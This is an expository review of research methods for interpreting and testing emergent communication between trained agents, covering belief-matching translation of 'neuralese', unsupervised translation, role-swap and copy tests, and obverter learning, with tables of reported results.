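Most of these experiments give agents enough symbols to use one for each attribute value. In *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025) gave agents only eight characters, in messages nine characters long. One attribute had 42 values, like the roots of verbs, and others had two or three, like tense and person. With so few characters, the agents had to combine them to express a root, as human languages combine sounds that mean nothing individually.

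The researchers divided the messages into segments without using the meanings. One method places boundaries where the next character becomes harder to predict, and another, byte-pair encoding, repeatedly merges common pairs of characters. They computed bag-of-symbols disentanglement for the segments and divided it by the score for single characters. A ratio above 1 was supposed to show that the segments were meaningful. With byte-pair encoding, the average ratio was above 1 in every emergent setting.

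Their control languages undermine this conclusion. With byte-pair encoding, the ratio was 7.8 for a language whose messages joined meaningful strings end to end, but 8.3 for a language of random messages. Single characters in the random language scored only 0.001, so even slight chance associations between segments and attributes produced a large ratio. The test also misses real structure. At most 8% of Arabic verb samples passed, compared with up to 76% for Spanish, because Arabic often interleaves the root with the grammatical pattern and both methods detect only unbroken strings.

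A second measure tests for fusion, in which one form expresses several attributes, as the Spanish ending "-amos" expresses person, number and tense. Gilberti and colleagues treated two attributes as one and checked whether topographic similarity rose. Each meaning had three attributes, a root (one of 42) and two grammatical attributes, so there were three possible pairs to fuse. Fusing the grammatical pair gave the highest topographic similarity in six of eight emergent languages, as it usually does in human languages. If each pair were equally likely to score highest, the grammatical pair would do so in at least six of the eight languages about 2% of the time. But on average, fusing it raised topographic similarity little or not at all, so the languages were at most weakly fused.

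A researcher can guard against chance by running the same extraction on shuffled data and keeping only the rules that are stronger than any found there. The remaining rules describe only the sender, so the next step is to change one part of a message by hand and check how the receiver responds. If A means "red", B means "blue" and X means "circle", replacing A with B in AX should make the receiver choose a blue circle. If it chooses a blue square or fails altogether, then even if the messages look regular, their parts do not have separate meanings for the receiver.

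## Translating messages into human language

Swapping the parts of a message shows which differences matter to the receiver, but it doesn't translate the message into human language. Machine translation systems usually learn from parallel texts, the same sentences in two languages. None exist for a learned protocol, because nobody speaks both the protocol and English. Having people and agents play the same game doesn't solve the problem either, since they may say different things in the same situation.

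Messages sent in the same situation can differ in meaning, as *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) illustrates with a driving game. Two cars that cannot see each other must cross a junction without colliding, and the agents driving them exchange vectors of 64 numbers, called "neuralese". An agent might send its exact coordinates when a human driver would just say "in the intersection". A method that pairs messages because they occur in the same situations would wrongly treat these two as equivalent. Andreas and colleagues give another example in slides on the work. People shown a difficult formula respond "not sure" or "dunno", while another speaker answers "yes", so counting co-occurrences would translate "yes" as "not sure".

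### Matching beliefs

Andreas and colleagues instead compare what the messages would lead a listener to believe. Two messages mean the same if they induce the same belief about the sender's state, which is close to Skyrms's account of meaning as information. Let x_a be what the sender observes, x_b what the listener observes, and z a message. The belief distribution follows from Bayes' rule:

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) = p(z | x_a) p(x_a, x_b) / Σ_x′ p(z | x′) p(x′, x_b)

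The score for translating z as z′ is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two beliefs, averaged over situations in which both messages are likely:

q(z, z′) = E[ D_KL( β(z, X_b) ‖ β(z′, X_b) ) | z, z′ ]

A score of zero means that the beliefs are identical. The best translation of an agent's message is the human phrase with the lowest score. Since there are too many possible situations to add up, the researchers estimate the score by sampling:

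1. Draw a situation at random, consisting of what the sender and the listener each observe.
2. Keep the listener's observation and draw several other states that the sender could have been in.
3. For each of these states, find how likely the agent is to send z and how likely a person is to say z′. The first figure comes from the agent's policy and the second from a small network fitted to transcripts of human play.
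4. Rescale each set of figures so that it adds up to 1. This gives the two beliefs, and from them the divergence.
5. Repeat for many situations and average.

In an invented example, a car is equally likely to be approaching the junction, crossing it or past it. The agent sends message M most often while the car is crossing.

| Message | Use when approaching | Use when crossing | Use when past | Belief that the car is crossing | Divergence from M (nats) |
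|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 10% | 60% | 10% | 75% | – |
| "Crossing now" | 3% | 24% | 3% | 80% | 0.007 |
| "OK" | 60% | 60% | 60% | 33% | 0.363 |

In the states where the agent sends M, people say "OK" 60% of the time and "crossing now" about 19% of the time, so a method based on co-occurrence would translate M as "OK". Belief matching translates it as "crossing now", although people seldom say it. Andreas and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose groups of people play in different ways and share no phrases, and one group's messages match the agent's beliefs exactly. Belief matching will then translate only into that group's phrases, however rare the group is.

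This calculation uses an ideal reasoner as the listener instead of the trained receiver, so a message can have an excellent translation even if every receiver ignores it.

### Where beliefs and behaviour part

The obvious alternative is to match messages by what listeners do in response. Andreas and colleagues compare the two approaches using a game with three shapes. One language has a name for each shape, while the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the target's size. Speakers of the first language always succeed, while speakers of the second succeed at most two times in three. For this to hold, "few" must cover one large shape, and "many" must cover a small shape and the hexagon, which is large.

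The best translation of "hexagon" into the second language depends on whether the aim is to match the listener's behaviour or its beliefs. "Few" is better for matching behaviour, because a listener who hears it will certainly pull the right lever, despite being wrong about the target's shape. A listener who hears "many" may pull the wrong lever, but it gives the hexagon a probability of one half, which is as close to the truth as this language allows, so "many" is better for matching beliefs.

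Andreas and colleagues chose beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them. The choice suits testers because they also need to understand the agents. Someone who read "few" in a transcript would conclude that the agent had seen a shape with few sides, and would make wrong predictions in any game where size was not what mattered.

### How much reward a translation can lose

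Matching beliefs also gives some protection to behaviour. If the translation score is at most D, then

expected reward with translation ≥ expected reward without it − √(2D)

In the driving example, the divergence D is 0.007 for "crossing now", so the expected reward falls by at most about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof uses a standard inequality to show that a small divergence limits how far the two beliefs differ in probability. A listener with slightly wrong beliefs misjudges the value of each act only slightly, so the act it chooses cannot be much worse than the best one.

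The result applies to a game with one message and one act. The reward must lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the act and what the two players observe. The listener must choose the act with the highest expected reward given its beliefs. The bound is no longer informative once the divergence D reaches 0.5, where it equals 1. For "hexagon" and "many", D is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the theorem guarantees nothing in the shapes game.

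The score can also diverge from the reward, because it gives most weight to situations where both the agent's message and the human phrase are likely, while the reward depends on all the situations in which the agent sends its message. A phrase that people use in only some of those situations could score well and still mislead listeners in the rest. Andreas and colleagues present the theorem as a source of intuition about idealised games and rely on experiments for realistic ones.

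### Colours, birds and cars

They tested the method on the driving game and on two referential games, one with colours and one with photographs of birds. They recorded nearly 400 driving games between pairs of paid volunteers, who exchanged more than 2,000 messages. In the main test, a listener receives a translated message and two possible states of the sender, and guesses which state produced the message. "Direct" translation is the method based on co-occurrence.

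| Game and direction | Random translation | Direct translation | Belief matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, agent to human | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Colours, human to agent | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Birds, agent to human | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Birds, human to agent | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Driving, agent to human | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Driving, human to agent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

Belief matching did best in every row. For colours, listeners even did slightly better with translated messages than with human descriptions, which scored 0.83, apparently because the agent had found a better way to divide up the colours than the people in the data. The translations were plausible but coarse. For one bird the best phrases were "large bird", "black wings" and "black crown", and for another they were "small brown", "light brown" and "dark brown".

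In the driving game, scores with translated messages were only a little above chance. Two agents sharing a protocol scored 0.85 on the same test, so the messages contained much more information about the sender's state than the translations conveyed.

The "human" listeners in the table were simple regression models that Andreas and colleagues fitted to score how well a set of words describes a state. Their scores matched real people's judgements 83% of the time for colours and 77% of the time for the other two games. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but it doesn't show how well a person would understand these translations.

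A second test measured driving performance. The researchers replayed one person's moves and messages from a recorded human game, while an agent drove the other car and received translations of those messages.

| Players | Reward | Games completed |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents sharing a protocol | 1.93 | 71% |
| Human recording and agent, belief matching | 1.54 | 67% |
| Human recording and agent, direct translation | 1.49 | 67% |
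| Human recording and agent, random translation | 1.35 | 64% |

Belief matching recovered about a third of the difference between random translation and a shared protocol. Even perfect translation might not have recovered all of it, because a recording cannot react to what the agent sends or does. Belief matching's advantage over direct translation is small and may not be reliable, since the test used only 100 held-out recorded games.

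### Translation without paired examples

Belief matching needs to know the situation in which each message and phrase occurred. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tried to do without this. Their translator learned from a pile of agents' messages about photographs and a pile of English captions from the same photograph collection, with nothing to show which caption belonged with which message. (They class the 2017 method as using parallel data, a description that Andreas and colleagues reject.)

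The translator was a language model trained first on English and then on the agents' messages. Two training tasks connected the languages. In denoising, the model had to restore sentences after the researchers shuffled or removed some of the words. In back-translation, it had to recover a sentence after translating it into the other language and back.

A successful round trip doesn't show that the translation is right. A translator that always swapped "cat" and "dog" would still recover every sentence. But some of the resulting English would make no sense, such as a dog on a windowsill chasing a mouse into a litter tray, and this could reveal the error. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) studies this idea with a model in which a fixed share of possible sentences is nonsense. Each message rules out every candidate translator that turns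 it into nonsense. The paper's simulation has 100,000 random candidates, one of them correct. If half of all sentences are nonsense, each message eliminates about half of the wrong candidates, and 17 messages should leave fewer than one wrong candidate on average. If only 1% are nonsense, it takes over 1,100 messages. Short messages about single photographs are a hard case, because nearly any caption would make sense for some photograph.

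Levy and colleagues trained agents on four referential games, each with ten candidate photographs. In the Random game, the distractors could be any photographs. In the Inter-category game, each distractor came from a different category. In the Supercategory game, the distractors came from the target's broad class, such as a cow when the target was a giraffe, and in the Category game they showed the same kind of object as the target. Messages had six symbols from a vocabulary of 64.

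The researchers compared each translation with five human captions of the photograph and kept the best score. BLEU measures how many word sequences the translation and caption share, on a scale from 0 to 100, and METEOR also counts synonyms as matches. The CLIP score uses a separate network to measure how well the translation fits the photograph itself.

| Source of messages | Target found | BLEU | METEOR | CLIP score |
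|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random game | 80% | 6.85 | 0.289 | 0.183 |
| Inter-category game | 78% | 9.21 | 0.310 | 0.191 |
| Supercategory game | 77% | 6.08 | 0.276 | 0.176 |
| Category game | 71% | 7.41 | 0.295 | 0.180 |
| Untrained agents | 14% | 0.07 | 0.115 | 0.151 |
| Chinese captions | – | 5.65 | 0.234 | – |

The Supercategory game produced the most varied messages, but they were the hardest to translate. Levy and colleagues had expected harder games to produce richer messages that were easier to translate. Messages from the Inter-category game translated best, perhaps because that game rewards agents for conveying what kind of thing is in the picture.

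The comparison with Chinese offers limited reassurance, because a system with a BLEU score of 6 can still make serious mistakes. For example, the system translated a Chinese caption about two zebras strolling on grassland as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field." Human captions have a CLIP score of 0.29, and even the best of the four games closed less than a third of the gap between the untrained agents' score and that one.

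The untrained agents are also too weak a baseline. By the researchers' measure, none of the word sequences in the translations of their messages occurred in the training captions, so the output was hardly English. Any fluent caption would share more words with a human caption, even if it didn't fit the picture. A better baseline would be each translation's score against the captions of a different photograph. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the table how much of the BLEU score comes from the messages and how much from the translator's tendency to write typical captions.

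Other evidence suggests that the messages did carry something a caption could express. Levy and colleagues examined messages from an Inter-category game with photographs of single objects. They found that for 67% of the messages, more than half of the photographs that prompted the message belonged to one broad class, such as animals. That share exceeded 90% for only 23% of the messages.

The researchers also found that translation scores for the same test pictures did not correlate between training runs. They conclude that each run produces its own code. This is plausible, but the scores would also be uncorrelated if they were mostly noise.

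### When no phrase fits

One of the published translations describes a table with "a laptop and a mouse", but there is no mouse in the picture. Levy and colleagues think the translator added the mouse because it had learned how long captions usually are. Another message, from the Category game, repeated a single symbol to the end and was translated as "A man riding a skateboard down a street." The photograph showed a man on a skateboard, but in a pavilion. Both examples come from the thousand best-scoring translations.

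A translator always returns its best match, even when no human phrase fits or the message is empty. This matters most for the Category game, where Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents used low-level features such as camera angle and background. If so, a caption about people and objects is the wrong kind of description, but the translator can only produce captions. The messages in that game had an entropy of 6.8 bits, enough to sort the photographs into about 110 equally common groups. Much of the detail in a ten-word caption must therefore come from the translator.

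Belief matching has the same weakness, but its score can reveal the problem. A tester should report both the divergence that remains after translation and the information in the message, measured as the divergence between the listener's beliefs with and without the message. The table continues the driving example. After message N, the listener assigns a probability of 10% to the car crossing and 45% to each of the other two states.

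| Message | Phrases available | Best match | Information in the message (nats) | Divergence remaining (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | Both | "Crossing now" | 0.363 | 0.007 |
| N | Both | "OK" | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Empty | Both | "OK" | 0 | 0 |
| Empty | Only "crossing now" | "Crossing now" | 0 | 0.511 |

Comparing the remaining divergence for N with the information in the message shows that the translation has lost all of that information, even though the divergence looks modest on its own. In the last row, a message with no content is translated into a confident statement about the car.

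A translator that is a large language model can also fill gaps from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines systems in which one language model describes another's internal activations in English. The test questions asked for facts such as a country's currency. As a control, the researchers withheld the activations and gave the describing model only the text that the other model had read.

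| Model | Best method with activations | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Access to the activations gave no advantage, so good answers were not evidence that the system had read the activations. In a further experiment, the describing model contained information that the other model lacked, and its answers often came from that information. The equivalent control for an emergent protocol is to give the translator everything except the message, then count as translation only what it adds when the message is present.

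### Scrambled messages and new cases

Mismatched messages can serve as a control here, as they do for pictures generated from messages. Their translations will be just as fluent as those of the real messages, so any difference in how well the translations fit the situation must come from the messages. Refitting the whole translator on shuffled data is also worthwhile, as it is with extracted rules, because it shows how good a chance match can look.

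*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) presents ShufflEval, a test designed with whales in mind, since nobody has a correct translation of their communication to compare with. The test translates a conversation one turn at a time, then uses a language model to judge whether the turns make more sense in their original order or in a random one. A translator that invents each turn separately should score 0.5, because the invented turns have no proper order.

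The researchers checked the test on Wikipedia articles that have English versions, in ten languages with little training data. Across 15 translation models, the test's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with ratings based on the English versions. For individual articles the correlation was only 0.54, so the test is better at ranking translation models than at judging a single translation.

ShufflEval would suit agents that exchange several messages, as in the driving game. It cannot assess a referential game that ends after one message. Even a perfect translation can fail the test if the order of the turns doesn't matter, as with cows that only call "I'm here. Where are you?" A translator could also pass despite consistent errors, such as swapping "north" and "south" throughout, because the conversation would still make sense.

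Paradise and colleagues want to avoid playing sounds to animals because doing so can disturb the animals. They argue that observation may be enough in the early stages of learning to translate, but that experiments may be especially useful for fine distinctions, unfamiliar content and counterfactuals. These are common concerns with trained agents, and replaying a message to a frozen network does no harm.

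A translation earns most trust when it predicts what the agents do in cases that played no part in making it. A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Freeze the agents and the dictionary.
2. Pick new situations in which rival translations give different predictions. If a symbol might mean either "red" or "bright", use a dark red object and a bright blue one.
3. Have someone who sees only the translation predict which situation produced the message and what the receiver will do.
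4. Have the same person write a message with the dictionary and send it to the receiver, to see whether it acts as the translation implies.
5. Repeat with mismatched messages and compare the scores.

*Speaking Your Language* (2024) partly achieves this. Its agents learned to communicate about spatial relationships with over 90% accuracy, and the researchers built dictionaries of the agents' language by measuring how strongly symbols were associated with meanings. The best dictionaries were over 94% accurate when tested, but we should expect a dictionary picked at random to be less accurate.

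As another check, Levy and colleagues suggest translating a message into English and back, then giving the result to the receiver. If the receiver still finds the target, the English version has kept the information needed to find it. A translator trained on round trips could pass this check by encoding the message in its choice of English words rather than in their meaning, but paraphrasing the English before translating it back, as in Denamganaï's test of listening, would remove most such codes.

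### Training agents to speak readably

Many recent systems avoid the need for a dictionary by changing the protocol. Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, first had large language models play a team task and recorded what they wrote to each other. They then trained small agents on the same task with an extra loss:

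L = Σ [1 − cos(c, h)]

Here c is the vector an agent sends. A language model wrote a message after making the same observation and choosing the same action, and h is that message's embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. The sum runs over agents and time steps. The loss is zero when c and h point in the same direction. The researchers' system, LangGround, translates an agent's message by finding the recorded sentence whose embedding is most similar to it. They report that the extra loss made communication emerge faster without reducing performance.

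Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, align short strings of discrete symbols with human concepts, again using data from a language model. They describe a three-way conflict between task success, brevity and readability. Another approach is to teach the agents a language from the start. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares agents taught this way with a version of LangGround in a hunting task. In plots of the deeper layers, the taught agents' activations cluster more clearly by descriptions such as "Prey South" and "Prey East".

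These methods test whether agents can do the task with messages that people can read. They provide little evidence about what agents would have sent without training for readability. A dictionary for an existing protocol can turn out to be poor, which is evidence about the protocol, but when readability is part of the training goal, a close match to English shows mainly that the training worked.

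A close match also doesn't guarantee that the receiver uses the readable part of the message. If a vector has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the embedding of a sentence, the part of it at right angles to that embedding is still 31% as long as the whole vector. That part can carry information that no translation would show. Testers can check for this by replacing each message with the exact embedding of its translation. If the team does as well as before, the sentence contains what the receiver needs. If performance drops, the agents may be relying on something that the English leaves out, although the receiver could also be reacting badly to an unfamiliar vector. Adding noise to the original messages, equal in size to the change made by the replacement, would help distinguish these explanations.

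*A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) describes an interface by Tucker and colleagues that leaves more of the judgement to people. It plots agents' messages on a map with labelled clusters, so that a person can see which cluster a new message belongs to. The map can also show that a message lies far from every label, which a single-sentence translation cannot do.

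## Testing whether the sender understands its own messages

An agent may not understand a message it sends, even if the message translates well and the receiver interprets it correctly. This usually can't be tested in a referential game because the sender has no way to receive messages, but it can be tested when agents play both roles. Lian, Verhoef and Bisazza (2024), in *NeLLCom-X*, cite the linguist Charles Hockett, who in 1960 listed interchangeability as a design feature of human language, meaning that speakers can produce any message they can understand. Trained agents can communicate perfectly without this feature.

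Suppose agents A and B both send and receive in Lewis's game with two states. When A sends, X stands for state 1 and Y for state 2. When B sends, X stands for state 2 and Y for state 1. Each agent has learned to read its partner's code.

| Sender and receiver | Message in state 1, and how the receiver reads it | Message in state 2, and how the receiver reads it | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | X, state 1 | Y, state 2 | 100% |
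| B to A | Y, state 1 | X, state 2 | 100% |
| A to a copy of A | X, state 2 | Y, state 1 | 0% |
| B to a copy of B | Y, state 2 | X, state 1 | 0% |

Training doesn't correct the mismatch, because A's messages go only to B and the reward depends on B's response. How A itself would read an X never affects the reward.

A tester can feed an agent's messages back to it, swap the two agents' roles, or pair agents that never trained together. In the example, the first test gives a score of zero. Communication still succeeds when the roles are swapped, so the second test is informative only if the tester also compares what A and B send in the same state. The third test gives mixed results if a second pair, C and D, settled on the same two codes, with C sending as A does, because A's messages then always succeed with D and never with C.

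### Playing with a copy

Researchers usually feed an agent its own messages by pairing it with a copy of itself. Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, gave each of two agents a random half of an image. After exchanging messages, both had to pick the right caption out of ten. Trained pairs had a high success rate, but when an agent played with its copy, the rate dropped to 10%, which the researchers give as the chance level.

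Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, found the same weakness in a game designed to be fully symmetric. One agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools, each described by a list of properties such as "has a pit" or "has a blade". They take turns sending one of ten symbols until one ends the game by choosing a tool. Both score 1 if it is the better tool for that fruit. For a peach, an axe is worse than a spoon but better than a hammer. Which agent sees the fruit and which goes first are random, so neither can specialise.

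Trained pairs chose the better tool about 97% of the time. Agents trained without messages did so 84.8% of the time, or 88.5% if they had memory, because some tools suit most fruits. An agent paired with a copy of itself chose correctly only 67% of the time. It would have done better by ignoring the messages and picking the tool that is more useful on average, so its own messages seem to have misled it.

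The contrast is starker in *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *From Grunts to Lexicons*. Two agents move around a 5 × 5 grid with two items. Each can see the score of only one item, and both must pick up the higher-scoring one at the same time, within ten steps. They cannot see each other, but each sends one of four symbols at every step. The similarity column in the table shows how closely the strings of symbols that two agents send from the same starting conditions match, with 1 meaning identical.

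| Training | Similarity of messages | Success with partner | Success with own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, playing each other | 0.22 | 98.7% | 6.5% |
| Two agents, also playing their own copies | 0.60 | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Three agents, playing each other | 0.53 | 97.7% | 94.4% |

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues define interchangeability as success with copies divided by success with partners. It is 0.07 for the first row, 1.00 for the second and 0.97 for the third. The ratio should be read alongside the success rates, because agents that failed equally often with copies and partners would also score 1.

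A 6.5% success rate is much worse than the 40% achieved by agents trained without messages, even though the researchers tested them only on games in which both scores were high and neither agent could guess which item was better. Misread messages may not be the only cause, because partners that must arrive together can also develop habits of movement that fit each other but clash with a copy's. To isolate the effect of the messages, a tester could keep B in the game and replace each message it sends to A with the one A would have sent from B's position.

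### Swapping the roles

Bouchacourt and Baroni also compared the two agents' codes directly. They trained classifiers to identify the objects in a game from the conversation alone. The classifiers named the fruit correctly 37% of the time and the first tool 31%, compared with 5.8% and 8.8% for guesses based on how common each object was. They then trained classifiers on conversations in which A had the fruit and B the tools, and tested them on the same objects with the roles reversed. Accuracy fell to the level of the guesses. If the codes were opposite, as in the example with X and Y, a classifier would get every case wrong, so the codes in this game appear to be unrelated.

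Role swapping is harder to interpret when each agent has trained in only one role. Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition*, had one agent always describe an item and the other always pick it out. In some runs, each agent also practised both roles by itself after every round. The researchers then swapped the roles and tested the agents on items with new combinations of attributes. The items were either simple shapes or everyday things described by 597 attributes, and the networks were either LSTMs or transformers.

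| Items and network | Swapped roles, no self-play | Usual roles, with self-play | Swapped roles, with self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, LSTM | 21.1% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| Shapes, transformer | 20.1% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Everyday things, LSTM | 19.3% | 78.2% | 34.5% |
| Everyday things, transformer | 25.6% | 86.8% | 86.2% |

Without self-play, one agent had not been trained to speak and the other had not been trained to listen, so they were bound to fail. The results in the first column are therefore not evidence that the agents' codes were mismatched.

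The last column shows that self-play usually let the agents exchange roles. But when Lovering and Pavlick plotted which words went with which attributes, they found that A and B used the same word for different things. This is possible because a receiver can understand more than one code. B's listening side had learned from A's messages, and in self-play B's speaking side learned to produce whatever its listening side could interpret. B could use different words from A, as long as both listeners interpreted them correctly. A high score after a swap is therefore evidence that the agents understand each other, but not that they use the same words for the same things.

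### Partners that never trained together

A third agent can remove the mismatch without any self-play. Suppose C joins A and B, all three play each other, and there are still only two symbols. C must read messages from both A and B without knowing who sent them, so it can succeed every time only if A and B use the same code. Since A already reads B's code correctly, it can then read its own messages too.

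Graesser and colleagues found that agents in groups of three, four, five, eight and ten communicated as well with copies of themselves as with each other. Their conclusion that a shared language emerges if and only if there are more than two users is too strong. Pairs can develop one if the agents also practise with their own copies, and larger groups can fail to. In a group of three with six symbols, for example, each agent could send its own two symbols and learn to read only the other four. *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game* (2017) notes that two agents may divide up the messages in this way, and suggests larger groups as a remedy. Larger groups probably help in large part because there are too few symbols for each agent to have its own.

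Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues offer a proof that three agents must converge, but it assumes that the less a new partner's messages resemble the old partner's, the worse an agent does with the new partner. That assumption rules out receivers that understand two very different codes.

The same reasoning helps to explain their results for 15 agents in a ring, each trained only with its two neighbours. Without self-play, an agent's messages could resemble those of a more distant agent more than those of a neighbour. Each agent has to interpret messages from both neighbours, who sit two places apart, so training pushes agents two places apart towards the same code and leaves adjacent agents free to differ. In a ring with an even number of agents, two codes could alternate without any failures between neighbours. With self-play, message similarity and communication success both declined gradually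 with distance, and agents could still communicate to some extent with others they had not trained with.

Graesser and colleagues tested play between strangers more directly. They trained two groups of ten agents separately, then let some members of each group play with members of the other. Agents that had never played each other succeeded 65.6% of the time when games between the groups were twice as frequent as games within them, and 52.4% of the time when they were half as frequent. Both figures are far above 10%, so the agents' skills were not limited to partners they had practised with.

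### The obverter method

Self-play trains agents to understand themselves. The obverter method instead makes every message depend on how the sender would read it. Batali's 1998 simulation used an early version, and Choi, Lazaridou and de Freitas (2018), in *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning from Raw Visual Input*, applied it to pictures of objects in eight colours and five shapes. The receiver gets the message and a picture of its own, and has to decide whether it shows the same kind of object. The sender composes the message as follows:

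1. Start with an empty message.
2. Try each of the five symbols as the next one. For each, run the sender's own listening network on the message so far, using the sender's picture in place of the receiver's.
3. Keep the symbol that gives the highest probability of "same object".
4. Repeat until that probability passes 0.95 or the message has 20 symbols.

Only the receiver learns from the result, and the agents switch roles every 20 batches of games. In the example with A and B, the reversed codes could not last. A reads Y as state 1, so it would send Y in state 1. B would misread this at first. As B learned the new reading, its own messages would change too, because the same network produces them.

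After 6,940 rounds, Choi and colleagues' agents answered correctly 93.1% of the time. Always answering "different" would have been correct about 75% of the time. Yet the two agents' messages for the same kind of object had no overlap. Each agent evidently understood its partner's code as well as its own, a case that Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues' proof rules out by assumption. By round 16,760, accuracy was 98.0% and the overlap between the agents' messages, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.82.

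With this method, the sender can only simulate a receiver whose task it could do itself, so both agents need the same design. As Choi and colleagues point out, this rules out games in which the sender sees one picture and the receiver chooses among several. An obverter agent is also more or less built to pass the copy test, so its score is not evidence that self-understanding emerged from the task.

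### Two agents or one network

Asking whether an agent understands its own messages assumes that there are two separate agents. Choi and colleagues remark that one can also interpret their results as those of a single network learning to describe scenes. This interpretation is more plausible when gradients pass through the channel, because the vector sent is then effectively one more layer in a larger network, as Lazaridou and Baroni noted. If that layer counts as a message, so does the output of any middle layer in an image classifier, and the term "communication" no longer distinguishes sending messages from computation in general.

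One reply is that the path gradients take during training does not determine what the message does afterwards. If REINFORCE and backpropagation happened to arrive at the same weights, the two pairs of agents would send the same messages to the same effect, although gradients crossed the channel in only one pair. On this view, what matters is how the parts work after training. The receiver has observations that the sender lacks, each agent can run on its own machine and keep acting if the channel fails, and another agent can replace either one. The later layers of a classifier, by contrast, normally see only what the earlier layers pass on, and do nothing useful alone.

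New-partner tests can measure how replaceable the agents are. A pair whose code works with nobody else is more like two halves of one network than the members of Graesser and colleagues' groups are. Passing shouldn't be a strict requirement, though, because two friends with a private code also fail with strangers. Requiring only that a new receiver could *learn* the code excludes almost nothing, since researchers can freeze the early layers of a classifier and train new later layers in much the same way.

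The dispute matters more on some accounts of meaning than on others. An internal activation can carry information and have a function, and Planer and Godfrey-Smith apply both ideas to signals inside a single creature. But a convention requires at least two parties, and meaning in Grice's sense requires an audience.

Two agents that share weights are still separate agents, because each has its own observations and memory. But each agent's partner is already its copy, so testing an agent with a copy of itself just repeats the ordinary game. A new partner has to come from a separate training run.

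Sharing only some of the weights may achieve very little. Lian and colleagues' agents each had a speaking and a listening network, which shared the vectors that represent words and meanings. The agents first learned a small artificial language in which "Tom Jerry chase" can mean that Tom chases Jerry or, if the speaker puts the object first, that Jerry chases Tom. An optional marker after the object identifies it. The researchers paired agents taught to put the subject first 80% of the time with agents taught to do so 20% of the time. Both had learned to use the marker only 20% of the time.

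The agents in each pair learned to understand each other but became extremely poor at understanding their own messages. In many pairs, the two agents dropped the marker and settled on opposite word orders, so each would take its own sentence about Tom chasing Jerry to mean that Jerry was chasing Tom. This is the reversed code from the example, and it arose in trained networks that used the same word vectors for sending and receiving. Lian and colleagues found that one turn of self-play after every ten turns with a partner prevented it.

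### Self-understanding and intention

An agent that communicates successfully with a copy of itself can recover the state that prompted its message, but it may not have used that ability when choosing the message. If speaking and listening are separate networks, the speaking network maps observations directly to symbols, and self-play only trains the two networks to use the same code. A tester could check this by freezing the speaking network, retraining the listening network on a new code, and seeing whether the messages change. An obverter agent has no separate speaking network, so retraining how it interprets messages would change the messages it sends.

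Obverter agents choose each symbol for its expected effect on a reader, which brings them a little closer to Grice's requirement that a sender intend to affect an audience partly through the audience's recognition of that intention. But the reader is always the sender itself, looking at its own picture. The sender would produce the same message whatever its partner knew or saw, and the receiver can answer correctly without any idea of the sender's aims. Failure to communicate with a copy of itself also doesn't show that an agent lacks intentions. A person can memorize how to tap out a phrase in Morse code, and mean it, without being able to understand it by ear.

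*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* tests the narrower question of whether an agent notices when its message has gone out wrong. Each agent receives an echo of the symbol it sent. The paper reports that the agents developed a circuit that detects when the echo differs from the intended symbol. In one control, the echo comes from a different episode, so the symbols have their usual frequencies but no connection with the current message. In another, both agents' symbols arrive in random order without labels, so nothing in the input marks either as the agent's own. The researchers also measured how much an agent's next message after a mismatch helped its partner.

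An agent can notice that the wrong symbol was sent just by comparing it with the one it chose, as a typist can catch errors in an unfamiliar alphabet. It would be better evidence of understanding if the agent responded to what the wrong symbol conveyed. A tester could replace some symbols with synonyms and others with symbols that would mislead the partner. An agent that understood its messages would have a reason to correct only the misleading replacements.

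### Efficiency and the language of thought

*The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (Zhang, 2026) uses agents' messages to challenge the philosopher Jerry Fodor's hypothesis that thinking consists of operations on structured, language-like symbols. If two agents develop their own protocol and then do worse when forced to use a human-designed one, Zhang attributes the loss to translation. Zhang argues that this loss would be small if the agents already thought in something like language, so a large loss would suggest that they think in some other format.

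In the experiment, two agents start in fixed corners of a 5 × 5 grid and must stand on a treasure together. Each sees its own position and the treasure but not its partner, and receives one of four symbols from the partner at each step. In one condition the agents learn what to send, and in the other the symbol follows a fixed rule based on the treasure's direction from the sender. Agents with learned messages took 28.7 steps on average, and agents with the fixed rule took 43.2, or 50.5% more.

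The agents can solve the task without messages. Each can walk to the treasure and wait there, and no cell is more than eight moves from a corner. A pair without messages could therefore finish within eight steps, plus some delay from the random moves agents make during training. Both groups took much longer, so the difference between them may only reflect how badly each kind of message interfered with learning to walk and wait. Training a pair without messages would have shown whether the learned messages helped, but Zhang did not do this.

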